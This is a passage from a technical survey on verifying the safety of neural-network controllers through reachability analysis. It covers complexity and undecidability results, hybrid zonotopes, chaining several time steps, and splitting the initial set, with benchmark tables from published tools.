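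Their proof encodes the subset-sum problem, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a target. For example, the list 3, 5 and 9 can reach the target 12 because 3 + 9 = 12. The digits of one state variable record which numbers to take, and the other variable holds a step counter and the running sum. At each step the map reads one digit, adds the corresponding number if the digit calls for it, and deletes the digit. The initial set contains every possible selection, so a list of 60 numbers gives a two-variable loop that runs for about 60 steps but has about 10¹⁸ selections to consider. With a single known initial state, a tool could easily answer the question by simulating those steps.

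### Without a fixed horizon: undecidable

If the horizon is unlimited, no algorithm can decide, for every ReLU loop, whether it ever reaches a given target set, even from one known initial state. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) proved this in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*. In their proof, the plant only adopts the network's output as the new state, and the network simulates a two-counter machine, a very simple computer whose program is a numbered list of instructions. Each instruction adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 from it unless it is already zero, or jumps to another line if the counter is zero. Such machines can carry out any computation, and no algorithm can decide for all of them whether the program ever stops.

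The state consists of the current line number p and the two counters. A simplified version of the construction works as follows:

1. For each line ℓ, the network computes a = ReLU(p − ℓ + 1) − 2·ReLU(p − ℓ) + ReLU(p − ℓ − 1). For whole numbers, this is 1 if p = ℓ and 0 otherwise.
2. If line ℓ increases a counter c, the network adds a to c. If the line decreases it, the network replaces c with ReLU(c − a).
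3. If line ℓ is a jump, the network computes ReLU(a − c), which is 1 only if the machine is at that line and the counter is zero. It adds a suitable multiple of this number to p.
4. If no jump occurs, it adds a to p, so that the machine moves on to the next line.

The network evaluates all lines of the program in parallel, but only the current line changes the state. The loop reaches the number of the last line if and only if the program stops. Schilling and Zimmermann's construction uses three state variables, six hidden layers and whole-number weights. One hidden layer is also enough, but the number of state variables then grows with the length of the program.

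The counters in this construction can grow without limit, unlike any physical position or speed, but the problem remains undecidable even when the state is confined to a bounded region. Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon (1994), in *Computability with low-dimensional dynamical systems*, showed that piecewise-linear maps in two dimensions can carry out any computation. The usual technique stores the computer's memory in the digits of numbers between 0 and 1, much as the subset-sum loop stores its selection. Bazille and colleagues accordingly list reachability as undecidable for continuous piecewise-affine maps of the unit square. Because ReLU networks are continuous, undecidability results that rely on jumps do not automatically apply to ReLU loops. This result does apply, as does the corresponding one for reach specifications, which ask whether every trajectory eventually enters a goal.

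The answer is unknown for systems with one state variable, for which Koiran and colleagues had to use more complicated maps. *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009) lists as an open question whether one-dimensional piecewise-affine maps can simulate every computer, and Bazille and colleagues still listed it as open in 2016.

Storing a memory in digits requires unlimited precision. If the map rounds each variable down to a multiple of 2⁻ⁿ after every step, only finitely many states remain and the problem becomes decidable. Bazille and colleagues proved that this rounded problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as any problem in NP. Two variables with 10 binary digits each have about a million combinations, which a computer can check one by one, but with 32 digits each they have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Rounding also changes the loop being analyzed, as it did for the doubling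 map.

Schilling and Zimmermann also show that, for plants that switch between finitely many linear rules, an algorithm can compute whether the loop reaches the target in one step, then in two, and so on. The algorithm uses automata that read the binary digits of the state variables. It eventually finds the violation if the loop is unsafe, but may run forever if the loop is safe. Undecidability means that no method succeeds on every loop, but it can still be possible to prove that a particular loop is safe for all time.

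### Smooth activations and answers up to a tolerance

Sigmoid and tanh networks are not piecewise linear, and their formulas contain the exponential function. Alfred Tarski showed in the mid-twentieth century that an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and comparisons. He also asked whether this remains true if the statements may contain exponentials, and the question is still open. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that such an algorithm exists if Schanuel's conjecture in number theory is true. Exact verification of a sigmoid controller, even over a fixed horizon, is therefore not known to be decidable in general.

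Smoothness does not help over an unlimited horizon either. In *Analytic one-dimensional maps and two-dimensional ordinary differential equations* (2021), Graça and Zhong proved that very smooth maps of one variable can simulate any computer even with small errors, although the variable's range must be unbounded.

Over a fixed horizon, the problem is difficult because of borderline cases, such as a trajectory that touches the unsafe set at exactly one point. Sicun Gao, Jeremy Avigad and Edmund Clarke showed in 2012 that the problem becomes decidable for bounded variables if the algorithm may use a tolerance δ. The algorithm then returns either "safe" or "unsafe if the limits shift by δ". A "safe" result is always correct, but the second result may be a false alarm if the system comes within δ of the limit.

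Zhang and colleagues presented one such tool, DeepNNC, in their 2023 paper on neural network control systems. It computes the lowest and highest value of each state variable at a chosen time to within a tolerance ε, for any loop with a known limit on how fast the final state can vary with the initial state. Suppose the initial state lies between 0 and 1, and the final state changes by at most 1 per unit of initial state. If simulations from 0 and 1 end at 0.2 and 0.4, the minimum final state cannot be below −0.2, and only an initial state of 0.4 could produce that value. If a simulation from 0.4 ends at 0.3, the lower bound rises to 0.05. The tool keeps dividing the interval until the bound is within ε of the lowest value it has found.

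Each simulation runs from the initial state to the chosen time, so no error passes from one step to the next. But the method handles several variables by nesting one search inside another, so 100 simulations per variable become 100 million for four variables. The limit on the rate of change can also grow exponentially with the number of steps. In Zhang and colleagues' bound, moderate values can give a factor of 1.33 per step, or about 1.56 million after 50 steps. They therefore estimate smaller, local limits, and the result is sound only if none of these estimates is too low. DeepNNC also returns a box, which can be much larger than the true set even if every side is accurate.

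### What the worst cases imply for a real controller

An NP-completeness proof shows that some instances are probably very hard, but a given controller may not be one of them. Tjeng and colleagues could verify large image classifiers partly because most of the units were stable, and stable units do not count towards the limit in Sälzer and Lange's result. The number of units that can switch within the states under analysis, summed over all steps, is therefore a more useful measure of difficulty than the size of the network.

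The undecidability proofs depend on carefully chosen weights, and training is unlikely to produce a network that simulates a computer by chance. *The computational capacity of the Logistic family* (2026) gives this intuition some theoretical support. It describes the ability to carry out any computation as a zero-measure phenomenon in the logistic maps x⁺ = r·x(1 − x), which means that a map with a randomly chosen r has this ability with probability zero. The result covers only one family of one-variable maps, so it does not settle the question for trained controllers.

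Sälzer and Lange, however, consider it unlikely that anyone will find a useful class of networks for which the problem is always solvable in polynomial time. Their conditions for hardness are so weak that practical networks readily meet them.

### How the pieces multiply

The direct way to compute a reachable set exactly is to keep a list of polytopes. In the first hidden layer, each neuron switches where its input is zero, which in the state space is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat boundary. If such a boundary runs through a polytope, the tool cuts the polytope in two and applies a different formula to each part. Boundaries in later layers cut the resulting pieces again. For a single hidden layer with m neurons and n state variables, the number of regions is at most

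C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n),

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the m neurons. This maximum rises quickly with both numbers:

| Hidden neurons | 2 state variables | 4 state variables | 6 state variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56 | 386 | 848 |
| 50 | 1,276 | 251,176 | 18,260,636 |

Akinwande and colleagues studied a car with four state variables and a network of 500 hidden neurons, for which the maximum number of regions is about 2.6 billion. The initial box is tiny and probably meets few of the boundaries between regions, but later sets may be wider.

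At the next step, the boundaries can cut every piece again. With 10 neurons and two state variables, the maximum is 56 pieces after one step, 3,136 after two and about 550 million after five. The single-neuron loop above shows that such growth can occur even when the reachable set is very simple. Its interval splits at zero in each step, so the list contains 2 pieces after one step, 4 after two and 1,048,576 after twenty, all equal to the interval [−1, 1]. In one dimension, a tool can easily detect that the pieces coincide and merge them. In higher dimensions, the pieces usually overlap only partly, and their union is rarely a single polytope.

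In other loops, the sets hardly split at all. With the plant x⁺ = 0.75x + u and the controller u = −0.5·ReLU(x), each step multiplies the state by 0.25 if it is positive and by 0.75 if it is negative. An interval around zero splits once, and each piece then stays on its own side, so there are never more than two pieces. The number of pieces thus depends on how often the sets cross a switching boundary, and crossings are more likely in a loop that stretches its sets.

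### Star sets and hybrid zonotopes

Storing each piece in a convenient form reduces the work per piece. A star set consists of the points

c + α₁v₁ + … + α_m v_m,

where c is the centre, the v_i are fixed vectors, and the coefficients α_i satisfy a list of linear inequalities. A linear map changes only c and the vectors. To cut the set along a neuron's switching boundary, the tool adds one inequality, so each star grows slowly. An exact analysis still needs a separate star for each piece, and their number can double with every unstable unit. The tool NNV uses star sets among other representations, and according to Zhang and colleagues it can compute exact reachable sets for linear plants but only enclosures for nonlinear ones.

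A hybrid zonotope packs the whole list into a single object. It consists of the points

c + G_c ξ_c + G_b ξ_b, subject to A_c ξ_c + A_b ξ_b = b,

where each entry of ξ_c can take any value between −1 and 1, but each entry of ξ_b must be exactly −1 or 1. Without ξ_b and the equality constraints, this would be an ordinary zonotope. Each choice of the binary entries gives one convex piece, which may be empty. For example, the formula 3ξ_b + ξ_c describes the two separate intervals [−4, −2] and [2, 4].

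Zhang and Xu (2026) state in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* that every unstable ReLU adds four continuous generators (columns of G_c), one binary generator (a column of G_b) and three equality constraints. After twenty steps, the single-neuron loop has added 80 continuous generators, 20 binary generators and 60 constraints, which take far less storage than a million intervals. But the 20 binary entries still have 2²⁰ combinations. Checking whether the set overlaps an unsafe region requires solving a mixed-integer linear program, which in the worst case means searching through all of them. The representation thus postpones the exponential work from building the set to checking it. This can save work in practice, because a good solver discards many combinations at once, whereas an explicit list contains every piece, including those irrelevant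 to the check.

### An exact set for a recurrent loop

Zhang and Xu apply hybrid zonotopes to recurrent networks, whose output at each step depends on the current input and on the values held in memory from the previous step. Bounding the memory and the input separately would cause dependency loss, since both depend on the same initial state. Earlier methods avoided this by expanding the recurrent network into a feed-forward one with a copy for each step. Zhang and Xu instead combine the set for the memory with the set for the current layer so that their shared generators and constraints coincide. Every pair of values in the combined set then comes from the same initial state.

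The method avoids constructing an expanded network, but it does not reduce the number of binary entries or their possible combinations, because every unstable unit at every step still needs its own entry.

Their main test case is a system of two carts connected by springs and dampers, with four state variables (two positions and two speeds) and a sampling period of 0.1 seconds. They trained a recurrent network with 4 memory units to imitate the plant and another with 8 to imitate a conventional optimising controller. The initial set is a box with sides of 0.5 for the positions and 0.25 for the speeds. Counting the initial state as step 1, they computed the exact reachable sets up to step 5:

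| Step | Unstable ReLUs so far | Binary combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 | 32 |
| 4 | 6 | 64 |
| 5 | 9 | 512 |

Zhang and Xu ran the example on a desktop computer but report no running times, so it shows that the method is correct but not that it is fast. The horizon is only 0.4 seconds of motion, and 512 combinations are few for a modern solver. At the same average rate of about two new unstable units per step, 50 steps would produce more than 100 binary entries and 10³⁰ combinations. The sets are exact only for the two trained networks. The plant network approximates the differential equation that the real carts follow, and the analysis does not bound the difference.

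### What simplification gives up

Zhang and Xu limit the number of binary entries to keep the number of combinations manageable. They use CROWN to compute a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the input of every unit at every step. The convex relaxation of an unstable ReLU replaces its graph with a triangle of area −lu/2. Of all the unstable units, the method encodes those with the largest triangles exactly, up to the limit, and relaxes the rest. The computed set is exact if the limit is at least the number of unstable units, and raising the limit never enlarges the set.

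For the carts, lowering the limit from 9 to 2 cuts the number of combinations at step 5 from 512 to 4. This saves computation when the solver is used to query the set, but the stored set does not shrink, because each relaxed unit keeps its three constraints and replaces its binary generator with a continuous one.

The relaxed set also contains states between the true pieces. If ξ_b in the earlier formula 3ξ_b + ξ_c may take any value from −1 to 1, the two intervals merge into [−4, 4]. For a vehicle that always passes an obstacle at position 0 on one side or the other, the exact set proves safety, but the relaxed set contains a collision. If an exact set overlaps the unsafe region, it also proves that the system is unsafe and shows which initial states are responsible. An overlap with the relaxed set does neither, because it may consist only of states that the relaxation added.

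The ranking by area is only a rule of thumb, because a unit with a large triangle may barely affect the final state if its outgoing weights are small, and a small triangle may matter if later steps amplify it. Zhang and Xu note that their method could use other rankings. The relaxed set is still linked to the initial states through the shared generators. A tool that replaces the whole set with a box or a zonotope of limited order loses that link, so wrapping and dependency loss can build up from one step to the next.

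## Does analysing several time steps at once stop the errors from accumulating?

Multi-step analysis still encloses the states in a simple shape such as a box, but does so less often. The tool chains several copies of the controller and plant, feeding each copy's output into the next, and bounds the last output directly from an earlier set. To bound the states at step T, it can chain T copies and start from the initial set. Many papers call this symbolic analysis, and call the one-step version, which boxes the states after every step, concrete analysis. Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab (2023) call a single chain over the whole horizon one-shot analysis and the one-step version recursive analysis.

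### Two steps, worked both ways

In one example, a vehicle has position p and velocity v, with p⁺ = p + v and v⁺ = v + u. The controller is u = −p − 2v, so v⁺ = −(p + v). After one step the velocity is minus the position, and after two steps both are zero, whatever the initial state. Both p and v start between −1 and 1.

A one-step analysis finds that p + v lies between −2 and 2, so its first box allows this range for both variables. The true states all lie on the diagonal where v = −p, but the box also contains the state (2, 2), which no trajectory reaches. The second step starts from the whole box and gives a range of −4 to 4 for both variables. A two-step analysis substitutes the first step into the second before it computes any range. The position after two steps is then (p + v) − (p + v), which is zero, and the velocity is also zero.

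A network with two neurons can compute this controller. With z = p + 2v, its output is u = ReLU(−z) − ReLU(z). An exact encoding of the ReLUs gives the ranges above. Linear bounds add an error: if z lies between −r and r, and the lower line of each ReLU has slope ½, they show only that u is within r/2 of −z. The ranges after two steps are then:

| Network bounds | Box after each step | Position | Velocity |
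|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Yes | ±4 | ±4 |
| Exact | No | 0 | 0 |
| Linear | Yes | ±5.5 | ±10 |
| Linear | No | ±1.5 | ±4 |

With linear bounds, chaining makes the enclosure much smaller but not exact. The remaining error comes entirely from relaxing the network, and it still accumulates inside the chain. The true value of z at the second step lies within ±2, but the error from the first step widens the computed range to ±5. The second copy of the network therefore has an error bound of 2.5 instead of 1.

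Chaining does not help in some loops. In the earlier loop with one state variable and two cancelling ReLU terms, a chain of any length gives the same growth as one-step analysis, because all the error arises inside the network. Reducing that error requires either tighter network bounds or splitting the problem into cases, as CLIPPER does for a chained computation of this kind.

Chaining, too, requires an intermediate range for every step, because the bounds on a ReLU or a nonlinear plant hold only over a stated range. But the tool uses these ranges only to set the bounds, and it keeps the relations between the variables.

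### What a full chain costs

Akinwande and colleagues add a second time step to a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) by copying all the constraints with new variables and setting the second step's input equal to the first step's output. The tool then minimises and maximises each state variable after the last step. Each copy needs its own binary variables for the unstable ReLUs and the plant's piecewise-linear bounds. Sidrane and Tumova estimate that n steps with m binary variables each take about 2^(nm) work in the worst case, although typical cases are easier.

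A safety proof also needs an enclosure at every step, not just the last. Computing each enclosure directly from the initial set takes chains of length 1, 2, 3 and so on, so 50 steps require 1,275 copies of the loop instead of 50. According to Sidrane and Tumova, who cite Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab, this direct computation gives the tightest sequence of sets possible with a given analysis routine, provided that the routine meets a technical condition.

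In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) tested how many time steps they could chain together and analyse exactly, using a solver that checks whether a list of logical and numerical conditions can all hold at once. In MountainCar, which has two state variables, a car must reach the top of a hill. Even with a single hidden neuron in the controller, chains of more than 38 steps took over 60,000 seconds (nearly 17 hours). For CartPole, which has four state variables, they could not verify any controller beyond 10 steps within that time.

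This may be because the MountainCar controller chooses among three actions at each step, so 38 steps allow up to 10¹⁸ sequences of choices. Converting the controller into an equivalent decision tree extended the limit to 64 steps. When Chang and colleagues chained only one or two steps at a time and enclosed the result in a box, they could run the analysis for 200 steps on MountainCar. On CartPole they ran it for 25 steps, one at a time.

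Linear bounds avoid the search over cases, but analysing long chains still takes a lot of time and memory. Rober and How used CROWN to analyse a ground robot whose state consists of two coordinates and a heading, with a controller that has hidden layers of 40, 20 and 10 neurons. The full-chain analysis computed 40 sets in 390 seconds, then ran out of memory on a computer with 32 GB. They estimated that all 52 steps would have taken 864 seconds, which implies that the time grows roughly with the cube of the number of steps.

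### Alternating short and long steps

OVERT, a method that Sidrane and three colleagues published in 2022, combines the two kinds of analysis. It rewrites the plant's equations as many functions of one variable and encloses each between piecewise-linear bounds. Where a function curves upwards, for example, chords bound it from above and tangents from below. OVERT then combines these bounds with the exact ReLU encoding in a MILP. At chosen steps, it computes a tight box by analysing the whole chain of steps since the previous tight box together. It computes the boxes in between one step at a time. Wrapping therefore affects the tight boxes only once per chain.

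Sidrane and Tumova measured the effect on a car whose controller has one layer of 100 neurons. They added up the volumes of the boxes over the horizon and divided by the total for the smallest boxes around a million simulated states. One-step analysis took 10 seconds and gave a ratio of 37.7. OVERT's alternation, on a schedule its developers tuned by hand, reduced the ratio to 4.9 but took 400 seconds.

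A fixed schedule takes no account of where the unsafe states are. Rober and How's method, CARV, uses long chains only where they can affect the verdict:

1. It computes the next box from the previous one and keeps it, however loose, if it avoids the unsafe set.
2. If the box overlaps the unsafe set, the tool looks back over a limited number of steps for a set that an earlier refinement has already tightened, and chains from there to the current step.
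3. If this does not remove the overlap, it returns to the initial set and recomputes the path to the current step in chains of the maximum permitted length.
4. If the overlap remains, it stops and reports that it could not verify the system.

Rober and How compared CARV with three alternatives on a double integrator with two state variables and on the ground robot, which has to pass two round obstacles:

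| Method | Double integrator, 30 steps | Ground robot, 52 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One-step analysis of many small initial sets | 20.8 s | 540 s |
| Full chain | 29.4 s | Out of memory |
| Fixed schedule | 1.8 s, not verified | 9.7 s, not verified |
| CARV | 3.1 s | 9.3 s |

For the robot, CARV used only one-step boxes until step 35, when a box overlapped the second obstacle. It then went back to the initial set and recomputed the path in chains of 10 steps. The fixed schedule also used chains of 10, but two of its boxes near the end still overlapped the obstacle.

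Rober and How varied the maximum chain length from 6 to 24 steps. Both methods failed with 6 and 7 steps and succeeded with 8. At every longer length they tried, only CARV succeeded. Longer chains leave longer gaps for the fixed schedule to fill with one-step boxes, which may explain why it succeeded at only one length.

They then enlarged the obstacles to test how much margin each method had. The fixed schedule, with chains of 8, failed when the radii grew by 0.002. CARV still worked with an increase of 0.20 using chains of up to 10 steps, and 0.29 using chains of up to 24. No method that encloses the states in axis-aligned boxes could have exceeded 0.33, so 0.29 was close to the limit. However, CARV's boxes may remain very loose away from the obstacles, so a new obstacle can require a new analysis.

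TTT, Sidrane and Tumova's method, needs no unsafe set and chooses the chain lengths to fit a time budget. It first computes the sets for steps 1, 2, 3 and onward, each directly from the initial set, until it estimates that a longer chain would exceed the budget. It then splits the remaining steps into chains of similar length. If the horizon is 20 steps and the search ends at 6, the remaining 14 steps become chains of 5, 5 and 4 rather than 6, 6 and 2, because a short last chain could leave the final set loose. The method spends most of its effort on the early steps, where errors have the longest time to grow.

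For the car, TTT reduced the volume ratio to 3.9 in 117 seconds, so it was tighter and faster than the hand-tuned schedule. With a controller of 200 neurons, it took 131 seconds instead of 378 and again gave tighter sets. The savings were smaller on two other systems, at 21% for a pendulum and 24% for TORA, the cart steadied by a rotating weight. TTT sometimes exceeds its time budget because it estimates that the time for a chain grows in proportion to the chain's length, when the growth can be exponential. A larger budget usually gives tighter sets.

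### Cheaper plant bounds, longer chains

OvertPoly, by Akinwande and colleagues, reduces the computation needed for each step in the chain. It lays a grid over the box of states and stores an upper and a lower value of the plant's update function at each grid point. It divides the grid cells into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. Within a simplex, the bounds interpolate linearly between the corner values, and binary variables select the simplex that contains the current state. Together, the bounds form a polyhedral enclosure of the function.

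The tool also records which variables depend on which others and leaves irrelevant equations out of each optimisation problem. This cut the time for a model of two vehicles with six state variables from 186 to 12 seconds, because each equation involves only two or three of the variables.

The car with four state variables and a 500-neuron controller was harder. Akinwande and colleagues covered its 50 steps in five chains of 10. OvertPoly verified it in 3,941 seconds, compared with 16,348 for OVERTVerify, the tool that implements OVERT. OvertPoly's final box had about 60% more volume than OVERTVerify's, which corresponds to sides about 12% longer on average.

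The network was not the main difficulty in this case. In a 30-step test, only 5 ReLUs required a binary variable. Encoding the plant bounds with fewer binary variables shortened the run by only 16%, and the researchers conclude that the number of these variables is probably not the main factor in the running time.

Another experiment varied the chain length from 1 to 20 steps on a six-variable model of an aircraft's rotation. OVERTVerify's total running time passed three hours at a length of 3, while OvertPoly's stayed below that even at 20. But at 20 steps, OVERTVerify's sets were several orders of magnitude smaller. Both tools used the same chain lengths, so the difference must come from OvertPoly's looser bounds on each copy of the plant.

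### How many steps are worth chaining?

The most direct evidence on chain length comes from *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, in which Cai, Fan and Bak replaced the camera with a network that generates images. They combined the image generator, the controller and the plant into one large network (composition), then chained copies of it (unrolling). The method rounds its result outwards to whole cells only at the end of each chain, so longer chains mean less rounding.

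For the braking car, with 10,000 cells and the controller running at 10 Hz, longer chains had the following effect:

| Steps per chain | Cells proved safe | Computing time (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 390 | 125 |
| 2 | 2,892 | 169 |
| 3 | 5,739 | 374 |

Moving from one step to two added about 2,500 cells to those proven safe and took 44 hours of computation. The third step added about 2,850 more but took another 205 hours. Simulations had already found 3,521 unsafe cells, so a fourth step could have added at most 740. At 20 Hz, three-step chains left far more cells undecided, but Cai, Fan and Bak still considered longer chains impractical. Each extra step adds another copy of all the networks and four more random inputs for the image generator.

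The other test, an aircraft steering along a taxiway, used an exact analysis of the network. Over time the reachable set settled to 383 cells with one-step analysis and 240 with two-step analysis. The second step raised the computing time from 51 to 3,955 GPU-hours. These times are approximate because they combine runs on different machines, but a 77-fold increase is far too large for hardware differences to explain.

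Much longer chains are possible with a very small controller. In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) studied large networks that propose a path from an input such as an image or a written instruction. These planners can have millions of parameters, too many to verify, so the researchers took one proposed path as fixed and verified a separate controller that follows it, with just two hidden layers of 8 neurons. Linear bound propagation could then cover all 100 steps in one chain. This took 101 seconds for a wheeled robot, 123 seconds for a quadcopter moving in a plane (six state variables) and 2,153 seconds for a quadcopter moving in three dimensions (twelve state variables). For both quadcopters, the tool first divided the initial set into four parts.

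These proofs cover discrete-time models and small sets of starting states around each path. When Nath and colleagues tried to cover a large initial set with a single path, the enclosure grew without limit. The same happened for a planner with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, although the simulated trajectories stayed close together. Larger controllers generally followed the path more accurately and made the true reachable set smaller, but made the computed enclosure larger. Chaining could not prevent this, because the growth came from relaxing more neurons at every step.

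The practical chain length therefore depends mainly on what each copy contains. Two or three steps are the current limit for networks that generate and process images. MILP methods use chains of about 10 steps for a car with four state variables, and linear bounds have worked with chains of 8 to 24 steps for a controller with 70 neurons. A chain of 100 steps has been practical only with controllers of about 16 neurons and small initial sets. Beyond these lengths, it usually works better to insert an intermediate box and start a new chain, even though the box brings back some wrapping. The same trade-off arises when a tool chains steps backwards from an unsafe set.

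## How much does splitting the initial set help, and what does it cost?

Chaining steps preserves the relations between them, but the tool still has to relax every unstable neuron over the full range of its input. Partitioning narrows that range by dividing the initial set into smaller cells, which the tool analyses separately. Every trajectory starts in one of the cells, so the union of their enclosures is sound.

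### What a smaller cell improves

The toy controller π(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) shows how splitting tightens the bounds on a single network. For x between −2 and 2, its true outputs lie between 0 and 1, but linear bound propagation gave −1 to 2. Splitting the input range at zero and bounding each half gives a combined output range of −1 to 1. Splitting it into four equal cells gives 0 to 1, which is exact. The kinks at −1 and 0 both fall on cell borders, so each ReLU is linear within every cell and needs no relaxation.

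The position of the cut matters as much as the number of cells. In the earlier loop with two cancelling ReLU terms, cutting the initial interval at zero stops the enclosure from growing, because both neurons are stable on either side of the cut and no state crosses zero. A cut anywhere else leaves zero inside one of the cells, and that cell's enclosure eventually grows at the same rate as without the cut.

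Where a function curves smoothly, halving a cell's width divides the approximation error by four, and it can make the cell narrow enough for its enclosure to shrink.

Splitting helps less against wrapping. In the earlier loop that rotates and shrinks the state, boxes of every size grow by a factor of 1.27 per step. Halving each cell's sides halves the excess, but three steps later the excess is back to its old size. Extending the horizon by 30 steps at the same accuracy therefore takes about ten halvings in each direction, or over a million cells for only two state variables.

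### How the number of cells grows

Cutting each of n state variables into k pieces produces kⁿ cells. Halving every variable gives 4 cells in two dimensions, 64 in six and 4,096 in twelve. With ten pieces per variable, the numbers are 100, a million and a trillion.

In low dimensions, the tighter bounds gained by splitting the initial set can far outweigh the extra computation. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021) splits the initial set of a double integrator into 16 equal cells and tests two methods on it. Reach-LP uses linear bounds on the network, while the older Reach-SDP uses a slower kind of convex optimisation that gives tighter bounds. The paper defines error as the area of the enclosure divided by the area of the smallest box around sampled states, minus one.

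| Method | Cells | Time | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach-LP | 1 | 0.63 s | 848 |
| Reach-LP | 16 | 9.87 s | 19.9 |
| Reach-SDP | 1 | 20.3 s | 206 |
| Reach-SDP | 16 | 347 s | 19.4 |

Splitting the initial set into 16 cells made both methods take about 16 times as long, but it cut Reach-LP's error by a factor of 43 and Reach-SDP's by a factor of 11. After splitting, Reach-LP, the cruder method, was almost as accurate as Reach-SDP and 35 times faster. It also verified a five-step task on which it had failed without splitting. Still, an error of 20 means that the enclosure covers 21 times the area of the sampled box. Everett and colleagues recommend splitting particularly for large, low-dimensional initial sets. In a later journal article, they replaced the linear programs with a closed formula, added other ways of splitting, and reported five times better accuracy than Reach-SDP in 150 times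 less computing time.

Splitting is now routine for harder systems. In the 2026 edition of the yearly competition, Sasaki and colleagues list the following partitions of the initial set among the successful proofs:

| Benchmark | Tool | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | CROWN-Reach | 8 × 8 × 8 × 2 = 1,024 |
| Navigation, standard controller | CROWN-Reach | 40 × 16 = 640 |
| Navigation, robust controller | CROWN-Reach | 5 × 5 = 25 |
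| Navigation, robust controller | immrax | 15 × 15 = 225 |
| TORA, ReLU controller | CROWN-Reach | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| TORA, ReLU controller | JuliaReach | 4 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 240 |
| Double pendulum | CROWN-Reach | 5 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 225 |
| Double pendulum | JuliaReach | 2 × 2 × 3 × 6 = 72 |
| Small car (unicycle) | JuliaReach | 3 × 7 = 21 |

Six of the quadrotor's twelve state variables start at exactly zero, so they need no splitting, and CROWN-Reach split only four of the other six. Engineers choose the partitions by hand, and the right number of cells depends on the tool. JuliaReach needed 20 times as many cells as CROWN-Reach for TORA, but only a third as many for the double pendulum.

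The number of cells also depends on the controller. In the navigation benchmark, a robot has to drive around an obstacle to a goal. The benchmark has two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The standard one was trained on individual states and the robust one on whole sets of states, which is meant to make a controller easier to verify. CROWN-Reach needed 640 cells for the standard controller and 25 for the robust one. CORA could verify the standard controller only by splitting repeatedly.

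The cells do not depend on one another, so a tool can analyse them in parallel. JuliaReach analysed its 240 TORA cells one after another in 66 seconds, or about 0.3 seconds per cell. With 240 processors it might have finished in little more than 0.3 seconds, but the total work would have been the same. Halving the cells in six directions multiplies the work by 64, so keeping the time constant would then require 64 times as many processors. CROWN-Reach ran its quadrotor cells in parallel and still took almost an hour.

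Splitting can quickly become infeasible. On the quadrotor, JuliaReach could prove the specification only for an initial box 100 times narrower in each of the six directions. Covering the full initial set would take 100⁶ boxes of that size, or about 300,000 years of computing at ten seconds per box. Larger boxes might also have worked, but CROWN-Reach needed only 1,024, so the tightness of the underlying method matters far more here than the number of processors.

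### Deciding where and when to cut

A uniform grid splits easy regions as finely as hard ones. Simulation-guided splitting, which Weiming Xiang and colleagues proposed, uses sampled trajectories to tell them apart. It draws a box around the simulated end states. The final enclosure is also a box and must contain this one, so if a cell's enclosure lies inside the simulated box, splitting that cell further cannot shrink the final enclosure. A greedy version always splits the cell whose enclosure extends farthest beyond the simulated box.

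Harapanahalli and colleagues instead watch how fast each cell grows, and they can split at any control step. Their method handles one control period as follows:

1. It bounds the network's output over the cell with CROWN.
2. It integrates the cell's enclosure over a fraction of the period, a tenth in their vehicle experiment, and measures how much the width has changed.
3. It extrapolates this rate to the end of the period.
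4. If the predicted width exceeds a limit set by the user, it returns to the start of the period and halves the cell in every direction. Otherwise it completes the integration.

The method has separate depth limits for integration and for network analysis. Cells beyond the network-analysis limit reuse the linear bounds that CROWN computed for the larger cell containing them, which keeps down the number of slow network analyses. Those bounds remain valid in the smaller cells, though a fresh analysis would give tighter ones. Using smaller cells for integration reduces the error from the width of the initial set, and additional network analyses reduce the error in the bounds on the control input.

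On the double integrator, they compared the method with four others over five steps. These are the results for the more precise of the two settings they tried for each:

| Method | Splitting | Time | Area of final set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReachLP | Uniform, 16 cells | 3.15 s | 0.010 |
| ReachLP | Greedy simulation-guided | 2.16 s | 0.088 |
| ReachLipBnB | Branch and bound | 3.68 s | 0.012 |
| ReachMM | Uniform | 1.47 s | 0.0090 |
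| ReachMM-CG | Contraction-guided | 0.83 s | 0.0075 |

ReachMM and ReachMM-CG use the same underlying bounds, so comparing them isolates the effect of the splitting rule. The contraction-guided version, ReachMM-CG, took 43% less time, and its final set was 17% smaller. The simulation-guided version of ReachLP was somewhat faster than the uniform one, but its set had almost nine times the area. This difference may be partly due to the measure used. The table gives the area of the set itself, but the simulation-guided version uses a greedy rule designed to keep the overall box small, so it stops refining cells inside that box.

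The gains were smaller for the vehicle with four state variables, where each split produces 16 cells. At two levels of splitting, the uniform version has 256 cells:

| Splitting | Network analyses per control step | Time | Final volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 16 | 1.85 s | 1.988 |
| Contraction-guided | Up to 16 | 1.58 s | 1.689 |
| Uniform | 256 | 4.27 s | 0.803 |
| Contraction-guided | Up to 256 | 3.33 s | 0.787 |

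Analysing the network separately for every cell cut the volume by more than half. The guided rule saved 14% to 22% of the time but reduced the volume by only 15% in one case and 2% in the other. With a larger width limit, the guided rule took 2.64 seconds at the higher level of network analysis, but its volume of 0.986 was larger than the uniform version's.

Splitting later in the horizon saves work because the tool analyses the extra cells for fewer steps. Over 50 steps, 16 initial cells require 800 cell analyses, while carrying one cell for 30 steps and then splitting it into 16 requires 350. However, a late split divides the whole enclosure at that step, including any states that the system cannot reach, so some cells may contain no real trajectory. All the variables may also have spread by then. For the quadrotor, halving every variable at a later step would produce 4,096 cells, compared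 with 64 at the start.

### Branch and bound

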